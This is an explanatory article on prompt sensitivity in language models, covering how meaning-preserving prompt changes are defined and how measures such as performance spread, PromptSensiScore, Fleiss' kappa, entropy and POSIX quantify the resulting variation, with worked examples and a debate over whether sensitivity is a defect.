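# Prompt sensitivity in language models: how it is measured, and whether it is a defect or a trait

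## What prompt sensitivity is

A large language model is a computer program that replies to text, called a prompt, with text of its own. Two people who want the same thing rarely word their prompts alike, and the model may answer them differently. For example, in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA 3.1, an open model from Meta, which actor played Newman in the comedy *Seinfeld* and also appears in the series *The Exes*. When the question began "What American actor and comedian known for playing the role of Newman", the model correctly answered Wayne Knight. When it began "What is the name of the American actor who played Newman", the model answered "Jerry Seinfeld co-star", which describes Knight without naming him.

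Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when the prompt changes but the task does not. Razavi and colleagues call the part that stays fixed the user's "information need". Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, call two prompts "intent-aligned" if they share the same goal, intent or meaning despite differences in wording or layout, or minor spelling errors. A deliberate change to a prompt is a perturbation, and a perturbed prompt that still asks for the same thing is a meaning-preserving variant.

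Prompt sensitivity also affects later models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reviews OpenAI's models across those generations and lists prompt sensitivity among the limitations that persist in all of them.

### What a researcher can change in a prompt

A change in output is easy to check, but deciding whether the task has stayed the same requires judgement. That judgement is much more reliable for some perturbations than for others.

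Changes to layout and punctuation are the least likely to alter a prompt's meaning, except where layout itself carries content, as indentation does in some programming languages. Replacing a space with a line break, for example, doesn't change what a question means. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a grammar, or set of construction rules, for prompt formats. A format consists of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The rules allow the separators, spacing, capitalization and list numbering style to vary but keep the words of the labels the same. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, differed by as much as 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. That was the extreme case; the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats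 was 7.5 points.

Readers can normally tell what a mistyped word was meant to be, although a typo in a name or number can turn it into a different one. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tried to check whether changes like these preserve a prompt's meaning. They count a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt keeps the information needed to reach it. A language model applied this test to 100 items for each pairing of a benchmark with a type of change, and three expert annotators labelled a further sample for the riskiest types, such as typos and words run together. All crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. Over six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging word-level change still lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points.

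In a multiple-choice question, a researcher can also shuffle or relabel the options. This leaves the question and the set of possible answers unchanged, unless an option refers to its neighbours ("both of the above"). The letter of the right answer can change, so a fair comparison looks at the content of the chosen option rather than its letter. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a study of medical language models, reports a mean flip rate (how often the answer changed) of 59.1% under shuffling.

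Relabelling can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate online content, includes a test that swaps the letters for "flag" and "do not flag". On one set of ethics items, Gemma-2-9B initially wrongly flagged 26% of the acceptable items and missed 6% of the objectionable ones. After the swap, it wrongly flagged 4% and missed 46%. Rewording the policy barely changed the model's error rates. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, cites a similar result for moral dilemmas. When Oh and Demberg replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", many of the models' apparent moral preferences reversed.

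Once a prompt is paraphrased, the claim that its meaning is unchanged needs defending. Some paraphrases change very little. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) includes instructions that differ by a single word, with "suitable answer" in place of "correct answer". Others unintentionally change the question. In a second pair from Razavi and colleagues, the original asks at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the variant asks at which "geographical location". Khartoum answers both, but naming a country or describing the river junction would be a reasonable answer only to the variant.

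Replacing words with synonyms carries a further risk, because many technical terms have no synonym. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model replace words throughout a set of test questions, with an instruction to leave specialist terms alone. In their own example, the model failed to follow this instruction. It changed the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of anything. Across 23 models, synonym replacement lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by an average of 7.72 points, while rearranging the grammar of the sentences lowered it by 1.64. Kostić and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that models rely on surface vocabulary, but some of it may be because the replacements removed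 the terms that questions were testing.

How many paraphrases count as failures depends on how strict the check is. In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two versions of GPT-4 rewrite the prompts of two benchmarks, corrected the results by hand, and asked annotators whether each sampled pair had the same meaning. The annotators said yes for 88% to 92% of the pairs, so about one rewrite in ten failed even after correction. The *ProSA* check covered only whole-prompt rewrites. It is stricter than the one in *Brittlebench*, which requires only that the correct answer stay the same.

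The *Brittlebench* test also assumes that a right answer exists. *MTI* (Jeong, 2026), which introduces a set of behavioural tests called the Model Temperament Index, pairs a question about "reducing employee turnover" with a less formal one about how a firm might keep "its staff from leaving". The two questions have the same content, but neither has an answer key, and a model that answered the casual version more casually would not obviously have made a mistake.

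Jeong also tests changes that most of the other studies leave out, such as framing, where the prompt presents the same facts as a gain or as a loss. "Ninety of a hundred patients survive" and "ten of a hundred patients die" are arithmetically equivalent, but they differ in emphasis, and a listener may take the choice of emphasis as a hint about what matters.

Prompts can also vary in the setting they describe. The model receives the same underlying question, once set in a hospital and once in a boardroom. A related test varies whether the prompt mentions an observer. These prompts can hardly be said to mean the same thing, since one contains information that the other lacks. Jeong makes the weaker claim that the task stays constant while its surroundings vary. Even that claim holds only for some questions. The setting is irrelevant to the boiling point of water, but it might well matter to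 advice on how to break bad news.

### Randomness, obedience and attack

Some variation in output looks like prompt sensitivity but has another cause, most commonly random sampling. A model generates its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software selects one. If the software draws at random in proportion to those probabilities, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A researcher who tries two wordings once each therefore cannot tell whether the wording or the random draw caused a difference.

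The usual way to remove the deliberate randomness is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Zhuo and colleagues use it, and Jeong gets the same effect by setting the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, to zero. Another method is to run every prompt many times and check whether answers differ more between wordings than within one. Romanou and colleagues did not use either method for all of their models. They made a single run, so they treat their estimate of prompt-induced variation as an upper limit when the model's output is partly random.

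Under greedy decoding, counting changed answers can give a misleading picture of a model's sensitivity. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.51 and option C 0.49, and a new line break turns these into 0.49 and 0.51. The answer flips, although the probabilities have barely changed. In another model, the same line break might cut the probability of B from 0.95 to 0.60, and the answer would stay B. Counting changed answers makes the first model look sensitive and the second look steady. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore use the probabilities, and count a model as sensitive if the likelihood of its answers shifts between wordings, even when the answers stay the same.

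Prompt sensitivity is different from obedience. If a prompt says "Act as a doctor" and the answer becomes more clinical, the model has followed an instruction. Jeong therefore describes a hospital instead of assigning a role, and the Index measures instruction-following under a separate heading.

Prompt sensitivity is sometimes hard to distinguish from instruction-following. Zhuo and colleagues use twelve prompts per test in four styles. One style gives the model a role and another adds requirements for the output, so some of the differences in results between prompts could come from the model following different instructions. Several of the near-identical prompts in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* ask the model to choose "carefully" or "now", and it is unclear whether "carefully" is decoration or a request. Lin mentions a prompt that changed from "Respond with one word only." to "Can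 you respond with one word only?" Any English speaker would treat these as the same request, but the second is literally a yes-or-no question.

Finally, prompt sensitivity differs from vulnerability to attack. An attacker looks for any input that makes a model fail, however odd. Sclar and colleagues also look for bad cases, since they search for the best- and worst-performing formats, but they include only formats that a "non-adversarial user" might plausibly choose. The difference is in which inputs are allowed. Studies of prompt sensitivity show how much depends on choices that ordinary users make without thinking, rather than how badly a model can behave when someone is trying to break it.

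### How models are tested

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method for scoring the answers. The tester inserts each question into a prompt template, which keeps the surrounding wording and layout the same from one question to the next. A multiple-choice template might contain an instruction to choose an option, followed by the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer". Changing the template therefore changes every prompt in the benchmark. A test is "few-shot" if the template includes a few solved examples and "zero-shot" if it includes none.

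The kind of model matters too. A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. GPT-3 was a base model, and Afridi and colleagues describe how users had to supply examples and formatting patterns for it to continue. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests, so users can simply state what they want. Chatterjee and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models and found that this further training does not necessarily make wording matter less.

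Researchers then score the answers using either heuristics or an LLM judge. Heuristic scoring applies fixed rules. One rule checks whether the output begins with the expected text. Another uses the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options instead of its written answer, and marks the item correct if the right option ranks highest. These rules take little compute and give repeatable results, but text matching can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. An LLM judge is a second language model that decides whether an answer is correct or good. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge that receives the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decides whether the response matches the correct answer in meaning.

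In psychology, reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. Lin distinguishes three forms. Internal consistency is how well the answers to several questions about one attribute agree. Test-retest reliability is how closely scores match when the same test is given again, which for a language model depends largely on randomness. Parallel-forms reliability is how closely scores match across differently worded versions of a test, and it tends to be low for a model with high prompt sensitivity.

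### Three views of the variation

Researchers disagree about whether the variation is a defect. Those who think it is argue that a model that can answer a question should be able to answer it however a user phrases it. Zhuo and colleagues take a similar view, and they hope that ProSA, their framework for measuring and explaining prompt sensitivity, will inspire the design of more robust models.

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how models are tested. They say rigid scoring marks correct answers as wrong when a new template changes the form of the model's answers.

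Jeong regards sensitivity as a trait, a stable tendency that varies between models and whose benefits and drawbacks depend on the use. The Model Temperament Index therefore gives it the neutral name "Reactivity" and treats neither a high nor a low score as a fault.

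## How the variation is measured

To measure prompt sensitivity, a tester usually runs every question under several prompts and marks each answer correct or incorrect. Measures differ in how they reduce these marks to one number. Some average the marks for each prompt and then compare the averages, which gives dataset-level sensitivity, or how much a model's average score changes between templates. Others first compare the marks for each question and then average over the questions, which gives instance-level sensitivity, or how much the result on one question changes between variants of its prompt.

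An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Three models classify four questions as asking about a person, a place, a date or a thing. Each model receives every question in four prompts with the same meaning. In the table, 1 is a correct answer and 0 an incorrect one, and the four digits in each cell are the results for prompts 1 to 4.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
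| Question 1 | 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Question 3 | 1 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Question 4 | 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Accuracy under prompts 1 to 4 | 75%, 75%, 75%, 75% | 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% |

Model X gets one question wrong under each prompt, but a different question each time. Model Y gets every question right under three prompts and every question wrong under prompt 4. Model Z gets the same two questions right and the same two wrong, whatever the prompt.

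### Comparing average scores

The simplest measure is the gap between the best and the worst prompt, which Sclar and colleagues call the performance spread:

spread = highest accuracy under any format − lowest accuracy under any format

Model Y has a spread of 100 points. Models X and Z both have a spread of zero, although Model X gets every question wrong under at least one of the four prompts. Its gains on some questions cancel out its losses on others in the average.

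The spread also depends on how many prompts the tester tries. Model Y's spread is zero until the tester adds prompt 4. Adding a prompt can raise the spread but never lower it, so any reported figure is a minimum. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of their tasks.

Trying many formats is expensive. With 320 formats and 1,000 questions, a full test takes 320,000 answers. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues introduced a search method, FormatSpread, that estimates the spread with far fewer. It treats the formats like a row of slot machines with unknown odds, which statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem. For each format, the program keeps a probability curve over the accuracy the format might have. The curve starts wide and narrows as answers come in. In each round the program does the following:

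1. It draws one value at random from each format's curve.
2. It picks the format with the highest draw and runs it on a small batch of questions that the format has not yet been tried on.
3. It updates that format's curve with the number of correct and incorrect answers.

Promising formats therefore get most of the questions, and the program soon stops testing poor ones. This procedure is called Thompson sampling. The program spends the first half of its budget looking for the best format and the second half looking for the worst. In the second half, it picks the lowest draw instead of the highest and keeps using the results from the first half.

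This search came within 1 point of the true spread among 320 formats using 51,200 answers, 16% of the full 320,000. Dividing the same number of answers equally among the formats came within 4 points, and another bandit method, which ranks formats by an optimistic estimate of their accuracy, came within 11.

Sclar and colleagues then used the search on models that were expensive to run. Over 53 tasks, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2. LLaMA-2-70B, with one solved example in the prompt, had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6. The two models' figures aren't directly comparable. Sclar and colleagues scored LLaMA's answers by the probabilities of the options, but they scored GPT-3.5's by text matching because OpenAI did not give access to its full probabilities.

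On a stereotype classification task, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. There was little pattern in which formatting changes helped. The separator and list numbering style had some effect by themselves, but capitalization alone did not predict accuracy. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes to a format in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what chance would produce. Improving a format step by step would therefore be ineffective, so FormatSpread samples formats from the whole range.

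Researchers still use the spread. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports it for ten instruction-tuned models. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive sentences from negative ones, the spread ranged from 2.8 points for Qwen-2.5-3B to 91.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Larger models did not have reliably smaller spreads, although ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between size and spread.

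A smaller spread isn't always an improvement, because a model can reach it by doing worse on its best prompt. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) found an example in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, which compares ways of training models to be less sensitive. One method, which puts all the wordings of a training example into the same batch, narrowed the gap between prompts mainly by lowering the best score. Sadrieh and Štefánik therefore report the best, worst and average score for each method. The gap between best and worst was still 40–57% of performance after every method they tried, on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

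The standard deviation across templates uses every prompt instead of just two. It is the typical distance between the accuracy under one template and the average over all of them:

standard deviation = √( average of (accuracy under a template − mean accuracy)² )

This measure is 43 points for Model Y and zero for Models X and Z. It is less sensitive to a single outlier than the spread is, but because it is calculated from the same averages, it also misses Model X's changes.

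Reporting both the spread and the standard deviation makes some errors easy to catch. With twelve templates, the standard deviation must be at least a fifth of the spread. Hua and colleagues report a spread of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.005 for Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, when an LLM judged the answers. These can't both be right, because a spread of 0.17 would need a standard deviation of at least 0.035. Their breakdown by judge also shows a standard deviation of about 0.005, so the spread may be a misprint for 0.017.

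Neither measure separates the effect of wording from random sampling. *ReJump* (2025), which uses a language model to extract the structure of another model's reasoning, deals with this by calculating a ratio:

prompt sensitivity = standard deviation across prompts ÷ standard deviation across random seeds

A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so changing it amounts to rerunning the same prompt. A ratio near 1 means that rewording the prompt changes the result about as much as rerunning it. *ReJump* calculates its ratio from three prompts and three seeds, so each standard deviation is based on only three values and is very imprecise.

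### Comparing the ranking of models

Many people read benchmarks to find out which model is better, and for them a change in score matters only if it changes the order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For K models without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's rank under one template and its rank under another. Hua and colleagues calculate ρ for every pair of templates and take the average.

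In the invented example, the order is Y, X, Z under prompts 1, 2 and 3, and X, Z, Y under prompt 4. Model Y moves two places and the other two models move one each, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is −0.5. Three of the six pairs of prompts have a correlation of 1, and the three pairs that include prompt 4 have −0.5, so the average is 0.25. All of the disagreement comes from Model Y, but the average doesn't show this because it describes the whole group.

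The number of models also affects ρ. If two adjacent models swap places in a ranking of four, ρ falls from 1 to 0.8, but the same swap in a ranking of seven lowers it only to 0.96. Averages from groups of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. When two models are nearly tied, a trivial difference in accuracy is enough to swap them.

Changing the prompt format can reverse which of two models scores higher. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B and found that when one model led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% probability that the other led by at least 2 points under a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant.

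Rankings can also stay the same while scores fall. In the *Brittlebench* tests, Romanou and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 for paraphrases, split words and changes to punctuation and spacing in zero-shot prompts, and above 0.94 for most such changes in few-shot prompts. Yet models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy in the same tests. If every model loses a similar amount, their order stays the same and the rank correlation shows no sensitivity.

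### Comparing answers to the same question

Measures calculated question by question do detect the variation in Model X. One of the simplest is what Hua and colleagues call perfect agreement, the percentage of questions that a model gets right with every template or wrong with every template. It is 0% for Models X and Y and 100% for Model Z.

This measure has a similar problem to the spread. It tends to fall as prompts are added, because each extra prompt is another chance for an answer to change. For Model X, perfect agreement is 50% with prompts 1 and 2, 25% with prompts 1 to 3 and 0% with all four. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that answer questions about images, reports the same effect in a real test. It counts a question as flipped if any paraphrase changes the answer, and the flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases. For MedGemma-4B, 12.4% of the questions with three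 paraphrases flipped. Individual paraphrases changed the answer 4.8% of the time, and this rate stayed stable however many paraphrases there were.

PromptSensiScore (PSS), the measure that Zhuo and colleagues introduce in *ProSA*, avoids the problem by averaging over pairs of prompts. For one question with n variants, its score is

S = (sum of |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| over all pairs of variants) ÷ C(n, 2)

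Y(p) is the mark for the answer to prompt p, and C(n, 2) = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. PSS is the average of S over all questions. An LLM judge can also mark the answers with grades between 0 and 1, and PSS is then the average difference in quality between the answers to two variants.

If the marks are just right or wrong, the formula becomes simpler. A pair adds 1 to the sum if one answer is correct and the other isn't, and otherwise adds nothing. When k of the n variants give a correct answer, each of the k correct answers forms such a pair with each of the n − k incorrect ones. That makes k(n − k) pairs, so

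S = k(n − k) ÷ C(n, 2)

The twelve prompts in *ProSA* make 66 pairs, and the possible scores are these:

| Correct answers out of 12 | 12 or 0 | 11 or 1 | 10 or 2 | 9 or 3 | 8 or 4 | 7 or 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the question | 0 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The scores for 11 and 9 correct answers match the worked examples in the *ProSA* appendix. PSS ranges from 0 to 0.55, not from 0 to 1. It is also symmetrical, so a question that a model gets right once in twelve attempts scores the same as one it gets right eleven times, although a user would probably call the single correct answer luck and the single wrong answer a slip.

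In the invented example, Model X answers each question correctly on three of the four prompts. Each question therefore scores 3 ÷ 6, and the model's PSS is 0.5. Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model highly robust if its PSS is below 0.1, so Model X is perfectly robust by the spread but very sensitive by PSS. Its PSS is also 0.5 if the tester uses only the first two or three prompts.

Model Y also has a PSS of 0.5, but the spread is more informative here. A user of Model Y only needs to avoid prompt 4, whereas a user of Model X can't solve the problem by choosing a better prompt, because all four are equally good on average. PSS doesn't distinguish failures caused by a prompt that is bad across questions from failures that depend on the combination of prompt and question.

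Both patterns occur in real models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) separated the two in four models and found that, on average, the combination of prompt and question accounted for 54% of the variation on individual questions, and for more than 70% on some tasks. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for every question. Sadrieh concludes that testers should measure the variation question by question instead of looking at the worst template. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) makes a similar case for free-form questions and looks at the whole distribution of answers to a question's paraphrases.

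### How accuracy limits PSS

A model that is nearly always right has few wrong answers to form mixed pairs with, so its PSS can't be high. The exact limit follows from the formula for S. Let a be the share of variants under which the model gets a particular question right, so that a = k/n. Substituting this into the formula gives

S = 2a(1 − a) × n/(n − 1)

PSS is the average of S over the questions, so it depends on the average of a(1 − a), which is the average of a minus the average of a². The average of a is the model's overall accuracy, p. The average of a² is p² plus the variance of a, meaning how much accuracy differs from one question to another. Therefore

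PSS = 2 × [p(1 − p) − variance of a] × n/(n − 1)

A variance is never negative, so PSS can't exceed

2p(1 − p) × n/(n − 1)

A model reaches this cap when it is right equally often on every question, as Model X is. Model Z is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the others, so the variance is as large as possible and PSS is zero.

With twelve prompts, PSS can be at most 0.55 for a model with 50% accuracy, 0.35 at 80%, 0.20 at 90% and 0.04 at 98%. The cap is below 0.1 when accuracy is above about 95% or below about 5%, so any model in those ranges counts as highly robust by the *ProSA* standard, however its errors are distributed over the prompts. A very accurate model's low PSS correctly shows that its answers seldom change from right to wrong, but anyone who knew the accuracy could have predicted it.

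The cap also affects comparisons between less accurate models. On HumanEval, a test of programming, Zhuo and colleagues report a PSS of 0.15 for both GPT-4o and Qwen1.5-72B. Their average accuracies were 79.8% and 57.9%, which put the caps at 0.35 and 0.53. GPT-4o's PSS was therefore 43% of its cap, and Qwen1.5-72B's was 28%.

An older statistic, Fleiss' kappa, makes almost the same correction. Researchers usually use it to check whether several people agree in their judgements. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect by chance, and it is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Hua and colleagues apply it to marks under twelve templates, treating each template as if it were a judge. For right-or-wrong marks, two templates disagree as often as PSS indicates, and by chance they would disagree with a probability of 2p(1 − p). It follows that

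kappa = 1 − PSS ÷ [2p(1 − p)]

Using kappa, which accounts for chance agreement, can change which of two results looks more stable. In the human marks that Hua and colleagues collected, Gemma-2's answers to ARC-Challenge had perfect agreement on 86% of questions, compared with 68% for GPT-4.1-mini's answers to MATH, a set of competition problems. Kappa was slightly higher for MATH, at 0.79 against 0.77. Each figure comes from 50 questions, so the difference in kappa is too small to mean much, but Gemma-2's large lead in perfect agreement does not appear in kappa. Kappa becomes unreliable when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, because the formula then divides one very small number by another, and it is undefined for a model that is always right.

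### Changes from one wrong answer to another

All the measures so far use only the marks, so they don't capture which wrong answer a model gave. Suppose that questions 3 and 4 in the invented example both ask about a person. Model Z gets both wrong under all four prompts. It answers question 3 with "place" every time, and question 4 with "place", "date", "thing" and "place". The marks for each question are 0 0 0 0, so both have a PSS of zero, although the prompt clearly affected the answer to question 4.

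Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose a measure for classification tasks that uses the answers themselves. For each question, they work out how often the model chose each category across the rephrased prompts. They then calculate the entropy of this distribution, a standard measure of how spread out it is, and divide it by the highest possible value:

sensitivity = −Σ p(c) ln p(c) ÷ ln C

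Here p(c) is the share of prompts under which the model chose category c, and C is the number of categories. The result is 0 if the model always chooses the same category and 1 if it chooses all of them equally often. Model Z's sensitivity is 0 on question 3 and 0.75 on question 4.

The calculation doesn't need an answer key, so a developer can use it on new questions before anyone has labelled them. For the same reason, a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a perfect score. High accuracy also keeps this measure low, as it does PSS, because a model that is nearly always right rarely changes its answer.

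Errica and colleagues add a second measure, consistency, which compares two questions that belong to the same category. It is 1 minus the total variation distance between their answer distributions:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

In this formula, p and q are the distributions for the two questions. For Model Z's questions 3 and 4, the consistency is 0.5. If a model has high sensitivity and high consistency, rewording the prompt causes similar mistakes on all questions of a category, and Errica and colleagues suggest that the prompt needs work. If sensitivity is high and consistency is low, they suspect the model itself. Consistency uses an answer key only to group the questions by category, not to check the model's answers, so a model that called every person a place would be perfectly consistent.

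Errica and colleagues tested four models on five classification tasks with 30 rephrasings each. After they excluded cases with a sensitivity below 0.05, the correlation between sensitivity and consistency was only −0.03. Llama 3 had a sensitivity of just 0.04 when it sorted scientific texts by field, but its consistency was 0.48 and its F1 score, which is close to accuracy here, was only 0.63. On another task, Mixtral's sensitivity fell from 0.20 to 0.01 when the prompt described each category in detail, and its F1 score rose from 0.67 to 0.79.

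Errica and colleagues also used the measure to find out what was confusing a model. When Llama 3 sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for, the ten questions with the highest sensitivity all asked about dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?" Dates belong under "Number" in this test, but the prompt did not include this rule. After the researchers added a sentence explaining it, correct answers to these questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. Much of the sensitivity on these questions therefore came from a gap in the instructions.

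### Changes in probability

POSIX, the index that Chatterjee and colleagues propose, uses the probabilities of whole responses instead of marks or chosen categories. For a set of N prompts with the same meaning, the model gives response yⱼ to prompt xⱼ. The tester then calculates how probable the same response would have been after each of the other prompts:

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log [P(yⱼ | xᵢ) ÷ P(yⱼ | xⱼ)]|

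P(yⱼ | xᵢ) is the probability of response yⱼ after prompt xᵢ. The logarithm of the ratio measures the relative change, and dividing by Lⱼ, the number of tokens in the response, makes short and long responses comparable. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the prompt sets in a test.

In the earlier example of a new line break, the model that flips from B (0.51) to C has a ψ of 0.04, while the model that stays with B as its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60 has a ψ of 0.46. If B is the correct answer, PSS reverses this ranking, giving the model that flips the highest possible score and the other model zero.

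POSIX values are easier to interpret as ratios. Llama-2-7B had a value of 1.12 when the template of MMLU questions changed, which means that switching prompts typically multiplied or divided the probability of a response by about three per token. Its value for spelling errors was 0.08, a change of about 9% per token.

Chatterjee and colleagues found that the kind of prompt change with the largest effect depended on the task. They tested eight models with 20 spelling variants, 20 templates and 20 paraphrases of each prompt. On multiple-choice questions, templates had by far the largest effect in every model, with sensitivity values between 0.81 and 1.67. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the largest effect in two of the three model families. Instruction tuning lowered Llama-2-7B's sensitivity to templates on multiple-choice questions from 1.12 to 0.81, but raised its sensitivity to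 paraphrases of open-ended requests from 0.25 to 0.66.

Adding one solved example to the prompt usually lowered POSIX. When the template varied, Mistral-7B's score fell from 1.22 to 0.20, but the instruction-tuned version's fell only from 1.46 to 1.39. A second and third example made little further difference. Larger models were not always less sensitive. On multiple-choice questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo was more sensitive than the 1-billion-parameter version.

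POSIX needs no answer key, so like entropy it doesn't distinguish consistently correct answers from consistently wrong ones. It also treats a change in the form of an answer much like a change in its content. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that two responses can mean the same thing but have very different probabilities. This may explain some of the large effect of templates, since a new layout can make a model write "(A)" instead of "A".

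The index also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the probability of every response given every prompt in its set. With 21 prompts per question, that makes 441 probabilities for one question and about 6 million for a test the size of MMLU. The index is often impossible to calculate for commercial models, whose owners may not provide these probabilities.

### The measures side by side

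In this table, "marks" are right-or-wrong results for every question under every prompt.

| Measure | Data needed | Level | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Marks | Dataset | Changes on different questions that cancel out; the result grows with the number of prompts |
| Standard deviation across templates | Marks | Dataset | Changes on different questions that cancel out |
| Mean rank correlation | Marks for several models | Dataset, for a group of models | Changes that affect all models alike; which model caused a reversal |
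| Perfect agreement or flip rate | Marks, or the answers themselves | Instance | How many prompts disagree; the result depends on the number of prompts |
| PSS | Marks, or grades from 0 to 1 | Instance | Changes between wrong answers; very high or low accuracy forces a low score |
| Fleiss' kappa | Marks | Instance | Changes between wrong answers; unreliable at very high or low accuracy |
| Sensitivity (entropy) | Chosen categories, no answer key | Instance | Whether answers are correct; works only for classification |
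| Consistency | Chosen categories and an answer key | Pairs of instances in a category | Whether the shared answer is correct; works only for classification |
| POSIX | Probabilities of whole responses, no answer key | Instance | Whether answers are correct; whether the content changed or only the form |

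## The view that sensitivity is a defect

Many researchers who measure prompt sensitivity want to reduce it. They argue that two people who ask for the same thing in different words have an equal claim to a good answer. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives the example of a medical prompt in which "dyspnea" replaces "shortness of breath". The two terms mean the same thing, so a model should give the same diagnosis for both.

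A small change in spelling can split a prompt into different tokens, so a model may process two nearly identical prompts very differently. Romanou and colleagues accept this, but they consider it irrelevant to users, who expect the same output either way. If typing errors lower a model's accuracy, people who spell badly get worse answers to the same questions.

Users can't easily avoid the problem, because they normally see one answer to one prompt, with no sign that another wording would have produced a better one. Advice on writing prompts helps only if some wordings are reliably better. Sclar and colleagues found little pattern to which formats worked, and Sadrieh found that a single template was rarely the best for every question. Zhuo and colleagues point out that users often rewrite a prompt many times to get a better result. That works for someone who can recognize a good answer, but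 many people ask a question because they don't know the answer.

Sensitivity also makes benchmark scores easy to manipulate. A developer can run a benchmark with a dozen templates and publish only the best result, and Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could help people do this. Sensitivity makes comparisons between models less reliable too. Sadrieh cites work by Mizrahi and colleagues, who ran 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking.

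The choice of prompt can mislead an honest tester as well. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply legal rules, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a standard prompt that contains solved examples. On one task, the model answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only about half. With a simpler prompt, the rate fell to 45.5%. The two prompts differ in more than wording, but a tester who used only the standard one might have concluded that GPT-5.4 couldn't do the task.

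The argument applies only if the prompts ask for the same thing and one answer is worse than the other. The clearest evidence for the defect view therefore comes from questions with a correct answer.

### The worst wording

An average over many wordings can hide the poor results a user gets from a bad one. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) therefore looked at the lowest score, which they regard as a lower bound on a model's capability. They used GPT-4 to help write ten paraphrases of each request in a condensed version of AlpacaEval, a test of how well models carry out general instructions. They then ran ChatGPT and six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on all eleven wordings of each request.

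According to Sadrieh, the gap between the best and worst prompts reached 45.48 points for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, which scored 9.38% on its worst prompt. This model had a better average than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its scores varied slightly more across prompts (a standard deviation of 0.156 against 0.133).

Cao and colleagues find the best and worst wording separately for each request and then average the results. A user would get the 9.38% score only by choosing the worst of the eleven wordings every time, and no single style of prompt produced it. The gap between best and worst also includes any randomness in the answers or the marking, because the highest of eleven varying scores will be above the lowest even if wording has no effect. The figure is useful as a worst case, but it exaggerates how badly the model does for most users.

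### Changes on single questions

Zhuo and colleagues argued that research on prompt sensitivity had mostly compared average scores between templates and so missed changes on individual questions. Their *ProSA* framework, published in Findings of EMNLP 2024, uses PromptSensiScore (PSS) to compare results question by question.

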